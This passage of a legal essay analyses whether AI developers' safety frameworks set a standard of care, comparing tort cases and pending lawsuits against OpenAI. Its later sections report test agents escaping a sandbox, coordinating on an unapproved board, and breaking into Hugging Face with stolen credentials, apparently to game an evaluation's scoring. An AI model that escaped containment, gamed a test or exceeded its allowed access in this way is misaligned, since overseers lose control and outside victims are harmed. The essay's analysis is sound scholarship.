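The frameworks differ on how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta's standard is whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack. Suppose a new model would help a novice a great deal, but a rival's model already offers the same help. The new model could easily cross OpenAI's threshold but fall short of Meta's highest one, because the novice could get that help elsewhere. Two developers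 could therefore each follow their own framework and still release equally dangerous models with very different safeguards.

The safeguards are also hard to compare. Anthropic's were the most specific, with seven criteria that included promptly fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether a safety case is adequate. xAI's framework, as quoted by METR, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

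### Promises that depend on competitors

The boldest of these commitments was to stop development, and agreement on it has since weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After that change, a plaintiff arguing that custom required a developer to stop would be without one of the best examples.

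In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had already reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports that this applied only if overall risk did not increase. That condition makes the clause easier to defend, because it resembles the argument that holding back one model does little good when attackers can use another. But OpenAI itself would judge whether its release increased the risk.

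On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed the company's preliminary finding on Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. One change took effect immediately, making token-level monitoring mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs. This monitoring checks a model's output piece by piece as it appears and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost.

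Two weeks later, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under the existing framework, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes OpenAI's current approach, including sandboxing (running models in isolated environments), safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. Someone injured in the autumn of 2026 would therefore have to establish which rules OpenAI applied on the day of the release, including whether the clause about competitors was still in force.

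### Whether these promises amount to a custom

A safety framework does not by itself prove an industry custom, because it records what a company says it will do and custom depends on what companies actually do. If every tug owner in 1932 had promised to fit radios and none had done it, there would have been no custom of carrying them. Frameworks still help plaintiffs by showing that the companies considered a precaution worth taking, but to prove a custom, plaintiffs would also need system cards, contracts with testers and evidence from people who worked at several developers.

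One objection is that a handful of companies is too few to set the standard of care. If the defendant is one of the five in the table, only four are left for comparison. Hurwitz and Lu question what industry practice means when a few firms may set it. They also cite *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), in which a Wisconsin appeals court described a private standard as voluntary and considered evidence that the committee behind it might not represent a broad cross-section. A developer could make a similar point about safety frameworks, because METR, which compares them, also introduced the idea in 2023.

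Only a few companies build the most capable models, so I don't think the small number that share a custom is the real problem.

The bigger weakness is that no catastrophic misuse of a language model has yet tested these precautions, and custom persuades jurors largely because it reflects lessons from past accidents. Developers do have experience with jailbreaks, which attackers attempt constantly, so their shared practices for finding and fixing jailbreaks deserve more weight than their shared guesses about how much help a novice needs to make a weapon.

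The defence could also argue that the rules are too vague to tell whether a company has followed them. Fortune (2026) describes such a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. Safety experts claimed that the company had left out safeguards against alignment risk that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate alone for extended periods, which it said the model had not shown. Jurors will struggle to find a common rule in five companies' frameworks if informed readers can disagree about what one company's rule requires.

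Frequent revision makes a common precaution harder to prove. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. The same revision, released that April, stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation later that year. Victims of an AI-run manipulation campaign would therefore find it hard to prove that a precaution was common. Victims of a biological attack could cite the fact that all five developers cover that risk.

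Courts have dealt with changing standards before. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's supreme court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let plaintiffs use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's new monitoring rule would not prove that a careful developer would have adopted it in 2025, but it might help prove that adopting it was feasible then, if the necessary technology already existed.

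More worryingly, developers could lower the standard together. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. Even without conspiring, if one company relaxes its rules because a rival has done so, and the rival then relaxes its own further in response, each can truthfully say that it is following industry practice.

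Following industry standards is not a complete defence under *The T.J. Hooper*, since a court can find the whole industry careless, but plaintiffs would still need evidence that it was. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California appeals court ruled against a plaintiff whose expert had offered only a personal opinion that the standards should be higher. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer could offer stronger evidence by producing the stricter rules that the industry used to have. A company that once promised a precaution would struggle to call it unthinkable, though it could say that experience had shown the precaution to be unnecessary or that competition had made it too costly.

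The developer might also argue that the frameworks describe voluntary efforts beyond what the law requires. OpenAI (2026) took a similar position in May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations and described some of its internal practices as going "beyond current legal requirements". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because tug owners had no statutory duty to carry radios either, and courts look at custom to learn what careful people do when no statute tells them.

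In the example case, the plaintiffs could probably prove a custom of testing safeguards before release, but a custom of letting outsiders do the testing would be harder to prove. Anthropic's earlier framework required red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but the criterion did not specify outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported outside tests of recent models, which is better evidence of practice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026, which places assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, inside the company. A pilot at one company is not yet a custom, but it suggests that a developer can give outsiders close access without stopping its work.

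The developer's best defense would be that its own staff had completed an equally demanding test. The plaintiffs would then have to show that outside testers tend to find flaws that a developer's own staff miss, or that this developer had reason to think so when it promised to use outside testers.

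## Whether breaking one's own framework proves negligence

The plaintiffs in the example case also have a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on what other developers do. The developer wrote that outsiders would test its safeguards before release, then released the model without letting them finish. American courts have heard similar arguments for more than a century, mostly about railways, shops and police forces. In these cases, someone was hurt after the defendant broke a safety rule that it had set itself and that no law required. The courts disagree about how much breaking such a rule proves.

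In most states, jurors may hear about a defendant's own internal rule, but the rule doesn't set the legal standard. New York does the same unless the rule required more than reasonable care, in which case breaking it is not evidence of negligence. Virginia's courts have kept such rules from the jury.

### A police car and a puddle

California's leading case arose from a car crash in Los Angeles in January 1962. Officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery in the rain with his siren on. He crossed an intersection, apparently against a red light, and hit the car of Arthur Dillenbeck, who died two days later. Weber said he had been driving at 30 miles an hour, while several witnesses estimated 40 to 60. A police training bulletin advised officers to slow to about 15 when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. The trial judge would not let Dillenbeck's family use the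 police bulletins as evidence, and the jury found for the city.

The state's supreme court reversed that judgment by five votes to two. Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) gives two main reasons why jurors should have been shown the bulletins as evidence of carelessness. First, an employer who writes a safety rule has already weighed safety against getting the job done. The police knew how dangerous intersections were and how quickly officers needed to reach a robbery, so their advice was good evidence that slowing down was practical. Second, disobeying an employer's safety rule may itself be careless.

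The first reason applies well to the example case. The developer knows better than any juror what an outside test costs and how long it delays a launch, and it decided the test was worth having. Whether the second reason applies depends on who stopped the testers. A manager who ignored the framework would resemble Weber. But if the executives who had adopted the framework decided to make an exception, nobody disobeyed an employer.

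Tobriner also allowed the city to tell jurors that it had written a rule from "an excess of caution", or that the rule didn't fit the circumstances. His example of possible excess was advice that officers should assume all other motorists are partially deaf. A developer that had put a model in a higher risk category only as a precaution could similarly argue that the category's safeguards were overly cautious.

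The Supreme Court of Indiana was stricter about what a judge may tell the jury. Ruth Ann Wright slipped in a puddle in the outdoor garden section of a Wal-Mart, and jurors saw a store manual that told employees to clean up spills at once. The judge instructed them that breaking the manual's rules tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". They assessed her damages at $600,000, less 30 percent for her own fault.

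Justice Boehm's opinion in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) ordered a new trial because of that instruction. Wal-Mart might have adopted its rules for reasons unrelated to safety, such as attracting customers with a clean shop or keeping spills off its merchandise. Even if Wal-Mart believed the manual described ordinary care, its belief was irrelevant because the standard is objective. Boehm reasoned that a company shouldn't incur liability by aiming higher than the law requires, just as it can't escape liability by sincerely believing that it was careful.

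Both courts would let jurors see the safety framework in the example case. In California, the plaintiffs' lawyers could also argue that the developer itself had judged the test necessary, because Tobriner treated an internal rule as an implied admission about what care requires. In Indiana, they would have to prove that a careful developer would have finished the test, regardless of what this developer thought.

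### New York and Virginia

In December 2001, Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease, returned to his row at the Metropolitan Opera in New York after the lights went down. Estelle Gilson stepped into the aisle to let him pass. He lost his balance and fell on her, and she tumbled down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the Opera's staff guidelines, ushers with flashlights were supposed to escort ticket holders when the lights were low, but nobody had escorted Taitt.

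In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court rejected Gilson's claim without a trial. Judge Ciparick's opinion held that the Opera had no duty to escort Taitt to his seat, and that its guidelines went beyond ordinary care and so "cannot serve as a basis for imposing liability".

In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*, a New York appeals court explained that breaking an internal guideline may be some evidence of negligence if the guideline asks for no more than reasonable care. Someone must therefore decide what reasonable care is before the guideline can count as evidence, but the plaintiff hoped to use the guideline to help prove that. In *Gilson*, the judges decided the question themselves in a single sentence. A judge who had never seen a test of AI safeguards would have little basis for deciding whether reasonable care required finishing one.

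New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in evidence internal rules which imposed a higher standard of care* describes a case, apparently about a subway train, in which an appeals court ordered a new trial on liability because jurors had seen internal rules stricter than the law. Plaintiffs in New York might therefore do better to leave a developer's most ambitious promises out of their case.

Virginia avoids the problem by excluding all such evidence. In *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983), the state's supreme court held that private rules are inadmissible "either for or against a litigant who is not a party to such rules", while acknowledging that most states admit them. In 1978, Woodrow Pullen had stopped a state highway department truck on a curve while he and a colleague cleared the roadside. Another driver came round the bend, swerved, and hit Frederick Nickens's car in the opposite lane. Nickens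 sued both drivers and won $30,000 after showing the jury a highway department diagram with cones around a work area. The supreme court overturned the judgment against Pullen.

The diagram also shows how such evidence can mislead. A highway department engineer testified that the cones were for stationary work, but this crew was moving along the road. Jurors might have blamed Pullen for breaking a rule that didn't apply to him.

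Virginia's rule can also hurt developers, because it applies whether the framework would count for or against them. A developer that had kept every promise in its framework could not use it in Virginia to prove that it had been careful.

### Whether this punishes careful companies

Cochran relied on Justice Harrison's opinion in *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), about a passenger who fell from a crowded streetcar. Harrison quoted a Minnesota court's warning that if a business owner's rules count as admissions, the more careful he is in making them, "the worse he is off". A company would then do best to have no rules at all. The argument has some force for AI. If two developers released equally untested models and only one had promised a test, plaintiffs would have better evidence against that developer, even though it had at least recognised the need for testing.

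Tobriner replied that safety rules prevent accidents, so an employer with good rules will almost certainly face less liability overall. He added that the employer can always tell jurors that its rule went further than the law required. The first point is convincing for a police department, whose cars crash often enough for a good rule to save money. It is less convincing for an AI developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen, because the developer would see little saving in an ordinary year.

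If breaking a framework proved negligence, developers would be more likely to write vaguer frameworks than to abandon them, because they have other reasons to publish them, including statutes that now require it. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns companies that plaintiffs may present language about best practices as a "self-imposed duty". She still advises them to adopt AI policies, but realistic ones that they can show they have put into practice. That is sensible, though the easiest way for a company to make its policy realistic is to commit to less.

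### Promises to test, safeguard, secure and publish

Tobriner considered an internal rule useful evidence if it specifically indicated how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. It didn't matter whether the employer called it a rule or left staff some discretion. But a rule so general that it merely restated the duty to take care would not help jurors. Some promises in safety frameworks would meet this test much better than others.

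A promise to test a model before release usually looks like the developer's judgment about minimum care. The promise is specific, its main purpose is safety, and making the test a condition of release implies that the developer can't responsibly judge the model without it. Some details may still exceed that minimum. For example, a developer that promised to use three outside teams and used two could reasonably say that it had promised more than minimum care required.

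Promises to apply safeguards at a capability threshold are harder to classify. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it considered the safeguards for High cyber capability "to be a necessary precaution", and a company that calls a precaution necessary will struggle to persuade jurors that it was optional. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards "we expect to need", which sounds more like a forecast. OpenAI also requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which nearly restates the duty of reasonable care. Jurors can more easily check whether Anthropic met its seven criteria, such as promptly fixing new jailbreaks, so the developer with the more specific rules supplies the better evidence against itself.

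Some broken promises to secure the model are better evidence of negligence than others. Developers guard the weights partly because they are extremely valuable, much as Wal-Mart may have mopped its floors to protect its stock, so breaking a security rule may be weak evidence of carelessness toward the public. Still, a basic measure such as limiting which employees can copy the weights seems like minimum care for anyone who holds a dangerous model. A promise to keep out a determined foreign government seems more like an aspiration, since Anthropic has acknowledged that a sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting in.

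Breaking a promise to publish test results is the weakest evidence of negligence. Publication lets outsiders check the developer's work, but it seldom prevents an injury directly. The victims of an attack would have to show that somebody, such as a public health agency, would have read the missing report and acted on it in time.

### The testing of GPT-4o

The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a San Francisco suit, make an accusation much like the one in the example case. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he was using, into one week to launch the model in May 2024. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, blames competition from Google and others. It alleges that employees whose names the plaintiffs don't yet know authorised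 the shorter testing "in violation of established protocols" and overrode recommendations to delay.

OpenAI cites its pre-release testing as evidence that it took reasonable steps, so the dispute is about whether that testing was adequate. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports are consistent with the allegation but don't prove what happened to this model. No court appears to have ruled on the point yet.

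The Raines would need to identify the protocol and show what it required. A week of testing would not have violated the protocol if it set no minimum length and staff completed every planned test by working in parallel. They would also have to connect the missing tests to their son's death. If the tests that OpenAI cut short concerned weapons and hacking, finishing them might not have shown anything about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

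### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The second dispute is about what a rule in OpenAI's framework meant. In February 2026, days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not applying all the safeguards the framework required. The missing safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for a model with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it.

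OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it had clarified its intention in the system card, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

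Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also points to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with High capability.

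OpenAI's reading may be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's caution about cyber risk. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule out that level of ability, yet it left the safeguards out because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. OpenAI's reading therefore made a safeguard depend on an ability that the company did not yet know how to measure properly.

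Jurors in a negligence case would be deciding what a careful developer would have done, so they would not have to choose between the two readings as a judge interpreting a contract would. An ambiguous clause is weaker evidence of that than a clear one. Even if OpenAI won the argument about the wording, jurors could still be asked whether leaving out the safeguards was reasonable.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding seems to have followed.

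The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Johnston and others also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the threshold's definition left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but said it was conducting a thorough review.

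In August, OpenAI said it was monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, in which the model acts on its own, for signs of misalignment. This suggests that such monitoring was practical in August, but it doesn't establish what the framework required in February.

The disputed safeguards would matter most to someone hurt by a model that acted against its developer's wishes, and much less to the victim of a human hacker. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a model behaves much as a criminal would, courts should let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Under that rule, a plaintiff in the first situation could reach a jury without proving that the developer had broken its framework.

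### Whether keeping the promise would have prevented the harm

Even if breaking a rule was careless, the plaintiffs must still show that keeping it would probably have prevented the injury. In *Dillenbeck*, the connection was fairly easy to see, because a driver who slows to 15 miles an hour has a much better chance of stopping. In *Godsey*, by contrast, the passenger herself testified that she fell because two men had pushed past her and broken her grip. The court held that the men, not the streetcar company, had caused her fall. Och thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs to prove in AI cases generally.

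The plaintiffs in the example case need to prove that the testers would have found the weakness the attacker used, that the developer would have fixed it or held the model back, and that the attacker would not have found another way. Each of these could be likely even if all three together are not. If each had a 75 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be only about a 42 percent chance that finishing the test would have prevented the attack. Jurors seldom make this kind of calculation themselves, but the defence's expert might present it to them.

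The same evidence can prove breach and undermine causation. On the earlier figures, a one in ten chance of finding a serious flaw made the test worth finishing. But there was a nine in ten chance that it would have found no serious flaw, in which case stopping it made no difference.

The attack raises those odds. Suppose the one in ten came from a one in five chance that a serious flaw existed and an even chance that the testers would find it. After the attack, everyone knows the flaw existed, so the chance that the testers would have found it rises from one in ten to one in two. The plaintiffs would then need more evidence to show that the testers would more likely than not have found it, and they would still have to show that the developer would have acted on the finding.

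The testers' own plan might supply that evidence. They would probably have found the weakness if the attacker's trick was on their list of methods still to try, but probably not if he invented it after the release.

The plaintiffs could also try to have the test finished now. If the developer had kept a copy of the model and safeguards as released, new testers who did not know how the attacker had succeeded could finish the plan in the time originally allowed. This would be imperfect, because testers' methods improve and few experts would have heard nothing about a famous attack. It would still be better than having experts guess what the first team would have found.

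The developer's past behaviour would help show what it would have done about a bad result. If it had always fixed the flaws its testers reported, it would look responsible, but that record would help the plaintiffs prove that another report would have led to another fix. The developer could argue more plausibly that one more report would have changed nothing if it had habitually released models with known flaws, but that argument would be dangerous to make in front of a jury.

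The plaintiffs might argue simply that if the developer had kept its promise, the model would not have been available until the test was over. But the attack came months after the release, so a delay of a few weeks would probably only have postponed it. Even if the attack had come in the first week, the developer could say that the timing was a coincidence. The promised test was meant to find weaknesses, not to keep the model off the market for a month. Similarly, if a driver is passing a tree when it falls only because he was speeding, his speeding is not a legal cause of the accident.

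Nobody can be sure what the testers would have found, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a court followed *Haft*, the California hotel decision, and shifted that burden to the developer, the developer would have to show that finishing the test would probably not have prevented the attack. That might be as hard for the developer as proving the opposite would be for the plaintiffs.

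### Changing the rule before release

Suppose instead that the developer had amended its framework a week before the release to make the outside test optional. The release would then not have violated the framework, but the old version would still be evidence that the developer had recently thought the test practical and worth its cost.

The reason for the amendment would matter more than the amendment itself. If the developer had learned that outside testers only repeated what its own staff had already found, dropping the requirement could be good management. If nothing had changed except the launch date, jurors might see little difference between amending the rule and breaking it. The standard of care is objective, so a company can't lower it by amending its own framework. For the same reason, Wal-Mart's manual did not raise the standard.

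The plaintiffs in *Raine* complain of a similar change to a different kind of rule. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, they say, OpenAI told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the new instruction was careless, without proving that anyone broke the old one. Causation may also be easier to prove, because jurors can read the conversations and consider what would have happened if the model had refused.

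A clarification published with the model, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, is harder to judge. If emails showed that OpenAI's staff had always understood the safeguards to be required only for models with long-range autonomy, the clarification would have explained the existing rule. But if the company's engineers had been preparing the safeguards until shortly before the launch, jurors could reasonably see the clarification as a late change to the rule.

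A developer that honestly amends its framework and gives reasons would usually be in a better position than one that breaks it, because jurors could see that somebody had considered the risk before changing the rule. The developer in the example case made no amendment, so it would have to explain why it was still publicly promising a completed outside test on the day it released the model without one.

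## Whether a published safety promise creates a duty or a deception claim

Publishing a safety promise can also have legal consequences. People injured in an attack could argue that a developer that promised to protect the public took on a duty to do so carefully, a theory called negligent undertaking. A state, or sometimes a customer, could argue that the developer deceived people by describing precautions it did not take. Negligent undertaking is a form of negligence, so it can lead to compensation for injuries. A deception claim generally can't, but one makes up half of the suit California brought against OpenAI in November 2026.

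### When promising protection creates a duty

People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from dangers they did not create, but someone who starts protecting them may have to do it properly. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the owners of a barge that ran aground blamed the Coast Guard for letting a lighthouse go dark. The US Supreme Court reasoned that the government did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, the government had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

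Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this idea to services that protect third parties, and California follows it. The defendant must have undertaken a service for someone else that it should have recognised as necessary for a third party's protection. It must then have performed the service carelessly and so caused physical harm. Even then, the defendant is liable only if at least one of the following is also true:

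- Its carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- It had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the other party or the injured person relied on the service.

In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said silicone breast implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical, a parent company of the manufacturer, Dow Corning. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, and the women argued that by doing so it had undertaken to protect future patients. California's Supreme Court ruled against them without a trial. Dow Chemical had studied silicones in general and had never undertaken to ensure that implants were safe, so it had no reason to see its research as necessary for these women's protection.

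The plaintiffs in the example case could meet that condition more easily, because the outside test's only purpose was to protect the public from misuse of the model. But they would have trouble showing that the developer had undertaken a service for someone else, since a company that tests its own product seems to be acting for itself. They might argue that it was also acting for the companies that build on its model, or for the governments that had asked developers to publish frameworks.

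The plaintiffs would also have to deal with *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A motorcyclist was hurt at an intersection where a property developer had agreed to install traffic signals but had not finished the work. The state's supreme court held that the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than it was before the developer promised the signals. The unfinished safeguards test looks rather similar, since stopping it left the model no more dangerous than before. The plaintiffs could answer that the AI developer, unlike the property developer, itself created the danger by releasing the model. That is a good answer, but it is an argument for ordinary negligence, and the promise adds little to it.

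Reliance is no easier to prove. The sailors in *Indian Towing* steered by the light, but few victims of an attack will have read a safety framework, and those who had could have done little differently. Reliance by somebody else would also count. If a government institute dropped its own planned test of the safeguards because the developer said an outside firm was doing one, the promise would have left the public less protected than if the developer had said nothing, and an official could testify to that. It would be much harder to prove that legislators had held off regulating the whole industry because of one company's promise.

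Section 324A may be more useful against people other than the developer. Dow Chemical was in roughly the position of an outside evaluator, which studies a product another company sells. An evaluator that tested safeguards carelessly could face a Section 324A claim if the developer relied on its report when deciding to release the model. The evaluator in the example case has a good defence, because the developer stopped it from finishing.

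### The undertaking claim against Sam Altman

One pending suit uses the theory against a developer's chief executive. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He says GPT-4o had for weeks encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Tech Justice Law's complaint dated 1 July 2026, Lines sues OpenAI for negligence and product defects but brings the negligent undertaking claim against Sam Altman alone.

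The lawyers argue that OpenAI owed consumers a duty to make its products safe and had set up teams to do that work. They allege that Altman was not expected to be mainly responsible for any of it, but took charge so that GPT-4o would launch a day before a competitor's model. They say he then ordered the teams to finish within days, although his own safety experts urged him not to. The lawyers rely on two of the three alternatives in section 324A, arguing that Altman increased the risk and that he had taken over a duty OpenAI owed to consumers. They don't argue that Lines relied on him, so their claim doesn't depend on whether Lines ever read one of OpenAI's promises.

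Suing Altman personally avoids two of the problems in the example case. He and OpenAI are legally separate, so he could have performed a service for someone else. If the teams would otherwise have spent months on their tests, his intervention also left consumers worse off than if he had not intervened, unlike the delay in *Paz*.

Altman's lawyers could reply that a chief executive who sets a launch date is doing his own job rather than volunteering to do someone else's. If every rushed deadline counted as an undertaking, almost any executive could be personally liable for a defective product. Lines may not need the undertaking theory, because company officers in California can be liable for harm they cause through their own carelessness.

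The lawyers also seem to have adapted part of this claim from another case. They write that the rushed testing contributed to "Sam's death", but their client is Michael Lines, who is alive. The error doesn't affect the legal theory, but a judge might want to know which of the alleged defects involved Lines.

All these allegations concern what Altman did inside the company. No court appears to have held that a developer took on a duty to the public just by publishing a safety framework.

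### Facts, boasts and promises

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case. A statement can break the law if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public, even if it is literally true or the company meant no harm.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) decided which corporate statements the law can reach. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike of relying on sweatshops in Asia. In press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials, Nike said, among other things, that the workers who made its shoes were paid in line with local law. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued on the public's behalf, alleging that these claims were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate.

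The Supreme Court of California decided, by four votes to three, that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is false or misleading. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers, and that it wanted them to keep buying its products. Nike's opinions on policy, such as how far American companies should answer for conditions in foreign factories, would still have full protection, the court added. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding it, and the parties settled before any court ruled on whether Nike had told the truth.

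A developer's account of how it tests its models looks much like Nike's account of how its suppliers paid their workers, while its predictions about how AI will change society look more like opinions on policy. The developer could argue that it writes system cards for researchers and regulators, and that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on how the company isolates its experiments. That argument is less convincing for business customers, who may care a good deal about security.

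A statement must also be specific enough to be false. Courts call vague boasts "puffery" and assume that reasonable customers don't take them as facts. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar Satellite* (2003), a California appeals court treated a promise of "crystal clear" television pictures as puffery, but let customers pursue claims that they had received fewer channels and a shorter programme guide than advertised.

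By that standard, "we take safety seriously" is puffery, and "outside testers completed their work before release" is a factual claim. Many statements in safety frameworks fall in between. When OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it gave a judgment that others could dispute, but the statement might still mislead if the company had no real basis for it.

A company that sincerely promises a test and later changes its mind has broken a promise but has not lied. A description of what the company does now is easier to challenge as deceptive. When the developer in the example case released its model, its framework still required an outside test to be completed before release, and the developer already knew that the test was incomplete. California could sue over that even if no attack had ever occurred, and it would not have to prove what the testers would have found.

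The injured people could not easily bring the same claim. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and in a deception case this usually means showing they relied on the false statement. They can recover only what the company took from them, and the victims in the example case never paid the developer anything. Lines can bring such a claim because he subscribed to ChatGPT Plus from at least May 2024 to June 2025. At the usual price of $20 a month, his refund would be about $280. He also wants an injunction, which would be worth much more to other users.

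### The attack on Hugging Face

California's suit arose from a test OpenAI ran in July 2026. The company was evaluating two models, one of them unreleased, in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to OpenAI's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

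In its August report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR said that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

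The attack closely resembles the worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI had not sold the agents' services to anyone, and no outsider had told the agents to attack. OpenAI therefore could not blame a criminal user in a negligence suit, although the developer in the example case would.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Florida had already sued in June, claiming that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). On 14 October, eight more states alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Those suits are mainly about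 ChatGPT's effects on its users. California's appears to be the first state suit over what a developer told the public about containing its most capable models during testing.

*The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, first uses OpenAI's warnings to show that the company knew of the danger. It says OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The general warnings are weak support for that claim, because a company can expect criminals to use AI for hacking without expecting its own test agents to escape.

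The lawyers' more specific allegation about notice is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI actually knew, but if it only missed them, the state would have to show that a careful developer would have noticed them.

According to the state, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. These are the state's summaries, so a judge would need OpenAI's exact words. "Robust" is close to puffery. The claim of constant oversight is easier to check against the attack, which lasted about two and a half days and which OpenAI says it learned of from the victim.

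OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission would help California's case most if OpenAI had told the public it was monitoring them in those ways.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking a policy would be evidence of carelessness in a negligence suit even if the public had never heard of the policy, but it matters in a deception suit only if OpenAI had led people to believe that it followed the policy.

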